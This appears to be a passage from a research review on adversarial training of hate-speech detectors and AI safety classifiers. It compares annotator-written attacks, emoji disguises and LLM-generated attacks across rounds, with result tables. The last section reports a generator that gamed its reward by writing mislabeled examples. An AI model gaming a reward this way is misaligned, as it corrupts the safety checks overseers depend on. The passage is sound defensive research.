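| Detector | F1, emoji attacks | F1, attacks without emoji | Accuracy, hateful emoji sentences in HatemojiCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before emoji training | 0.490 | 0.847 | 71.7% |
| After one round | 0.769 | 0.837 | 88.7% |
| After two rounds | 0.762 | 0.842 | 85.0% |
| After three rounds | 0.755 | 0.844 | 87.7% |

The test set of emoji attacks has only 593 texts, too few to distinguish the last three detectors. Annotators wrote part of it to fool the original detector, so the rise from 0.490 to 0.769 probably overstates the improvement. The 17-point gain on HatemojiCheck is a fairer estimate, because HatemojiCheck was written without responding to a detector's outputs.

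Training the detector on emoji hardly affected its performance on the earlier attacks. Kirk and colleagues kept all the old training data and chose each new version partly by its score on the old tests, so their result shows that an operator who keeps that data can train a detector on a new kind of disguise with little loss of performance on the old ones. Annotators could still fool the retrained detector. Their success rate fell by 24 points after the first retraining and by only one more point after the second.

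### Do the gains carry over to ordinary posts?

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models, including four of Vidgen and colleagues' detectors, on dated Reddit comments and sentences with new words. They conclude that training on attacks does not help detectors handle changing language, because the later detectors did worse than the "round-1 model".

That name is misleading. *LFTW R1 Target*, the model's download page by Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, describes the model as the target of round 1, which means it had not yet trained on any attacks. The HateCheck scores in the two papers also fit this reading. So the comparison is very probably between no rounds of attack and one, two or three. All scores except those in the last column are macro F1.

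| Rounds in training | HateCheck | Dynabench | HateXplain | Implicit Hate Corpus | Reddit comments | Labels changed by new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.624 | 0.583 | 0.699 | 0.615 | 0.598 | 3.5% |
| One | 0.830 | 0.702 | 0.699 | 0.638 | 0.553 | 5.9% |
| Two | 0.921 | 0.812 | 0.710 | 0.618 | 0.564 | 5.0% |
| Three | 0.949 | 0.810 | 0.708 | 0.649 | 0.592 | 6.5% |

The gains are large on HateCheck and on Dynabench, whose test texts come from the same four rounds. They are small on HateXplain and the Implicit Hate Corpus, which consist of social media posts. On the Reddit comments, the detector with three rounds of training scored almost the same as the one with none, and the other two scored lower.

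One possible reply is that the Reddit comments and new words test language change, while the rounds were meant to prepare detectors for deliberate attacks.

This is a good reply to the results on new words. The number of sentence pairs with changed labels rose from about 12 to between 17 and 22, out of roughly 340. Nearly all the sentences are harmless, so the rise is weak evidence about how much hate the detectors miss.

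The Reddit comparison also suffers from conflicting definitions. Most of the attacks in that dataset are on individuals, but Vidgen and colleagues' annotators labelled personal abuse as "not hate" and deliberately included it in round 2. A detector could therefore lose points on the Reddit comments for applying what it had learned. Machine translation may also have removed some of the features the detectors had learned to recognise.

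But the reply doesn't fully explain away the results. The yearly scores imply that the detector with no attack training caught about 26% of the hateful comments and flagged about 4% of the harmless ones. After three rounds, the figures were about 30% and 10%. An operator would have to weigh the extra false alarms against better resistance to attack, even if nobody on the platform was attacking the detector. The conflicting definitions can't easily explain the rise in false alarms, since training a detector to ignore personal abuse should reduce them. A different threshold might explain it, and comparing the detectors' AUC would help to show whether it does.

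Research on answering questions about a text supports the same conclusion. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either to fool a model or without a model present. Models trained on the questions written to fool a model usually did better than the others on similar adversarial collections, but worse on a varied set of questions from other sources. Because the assignment was random, differences between the workers are unlikely to explain these results.

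### Would more rounds help?

Three or four rounds may be too few. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages. In each round, workers wrote 550 statements under each of three conditions: with no model to fool, with a model that never changed, and with a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

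Other workers then labelled each statement without seeing the writer's label, which left about 7,000 statements per condition. The researchers tested the resulting models on about 980 statements that experts had written without a model to fool.

For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary statements was the most accurate. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against a changing model was best, with 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. The statements written against the changing model also became more complex from round to round, while the others did not. This is some evidence that retraining led the workers to find new attacks.

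Neither hate speech study had a comparison group of annotators writing ordinary texts. Vidgen and colleagues' detector might have improved as much from 40,000 carefully labelled texts that nobody wrote to fool it. Wallace and colleagues' results suggest this is a real possibility in the early rounds, although their rounds were much smaller. They also estimate that each attack cost about twice as much as an ordinary example, so a fair comparison would give the ordinary group more texts.

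The benefit did not extend beyond the ten passages. On two outside test sets, all three models scored about the same as the starting model. People were also still far more accurate on the original passages, at 93.2%, even though the models had trained on roughly 700 statements about each passage. Hate speech covers far more subjects than ten passages do, so an operator might need many more attacks to get the same coverage.

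Improvement may also stop for reasons that extra rounds can't fix. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) proves that when data collection and training simply alternate, performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds. It also describes a more complex design, with several layers of collection and training, that guarantees more progress. The early plateaus in both hate speech studies fit the theory but don't confirm it, since the annotators' instructions and the small test sets could also explain them.

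### Language models as attackers

A language model can write attacks much faster than a team of annotators, and several recent methods use one to make the rounds cheaper. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025), a text generator and a safety classifier take turns training: the generator learns to produce texts that the classifier gets wrong, and the classifier then trains on its mistakes. *CHILLGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to Chinese over three iterations, and its generator also rates the quality of its own texts.

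Automated attackers can succeed by producing mislabeled texts. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), the generator was rewarded for examples that were hard to classify. It soon learned to write unsafe responses where it should have written safe ones, and the reverse. These examples appeared hard to classify because they didn't match their labels. Human rounds guard against this by having other people check the texts, and automated rounds need an equally independent check.

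Automation also makes it practical to test every version of the attacker against every version of the defence. *FORK* (2026) does this for a different kind of safety system, with four updates on each side. The defence improved mostly in the early rounds, after which average attack success stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. Newer attackers still did slightly better against the version they had trained to beat. These results come from the 65 cases used in training, so they don't show how the system would handle unfamiliar attacks.
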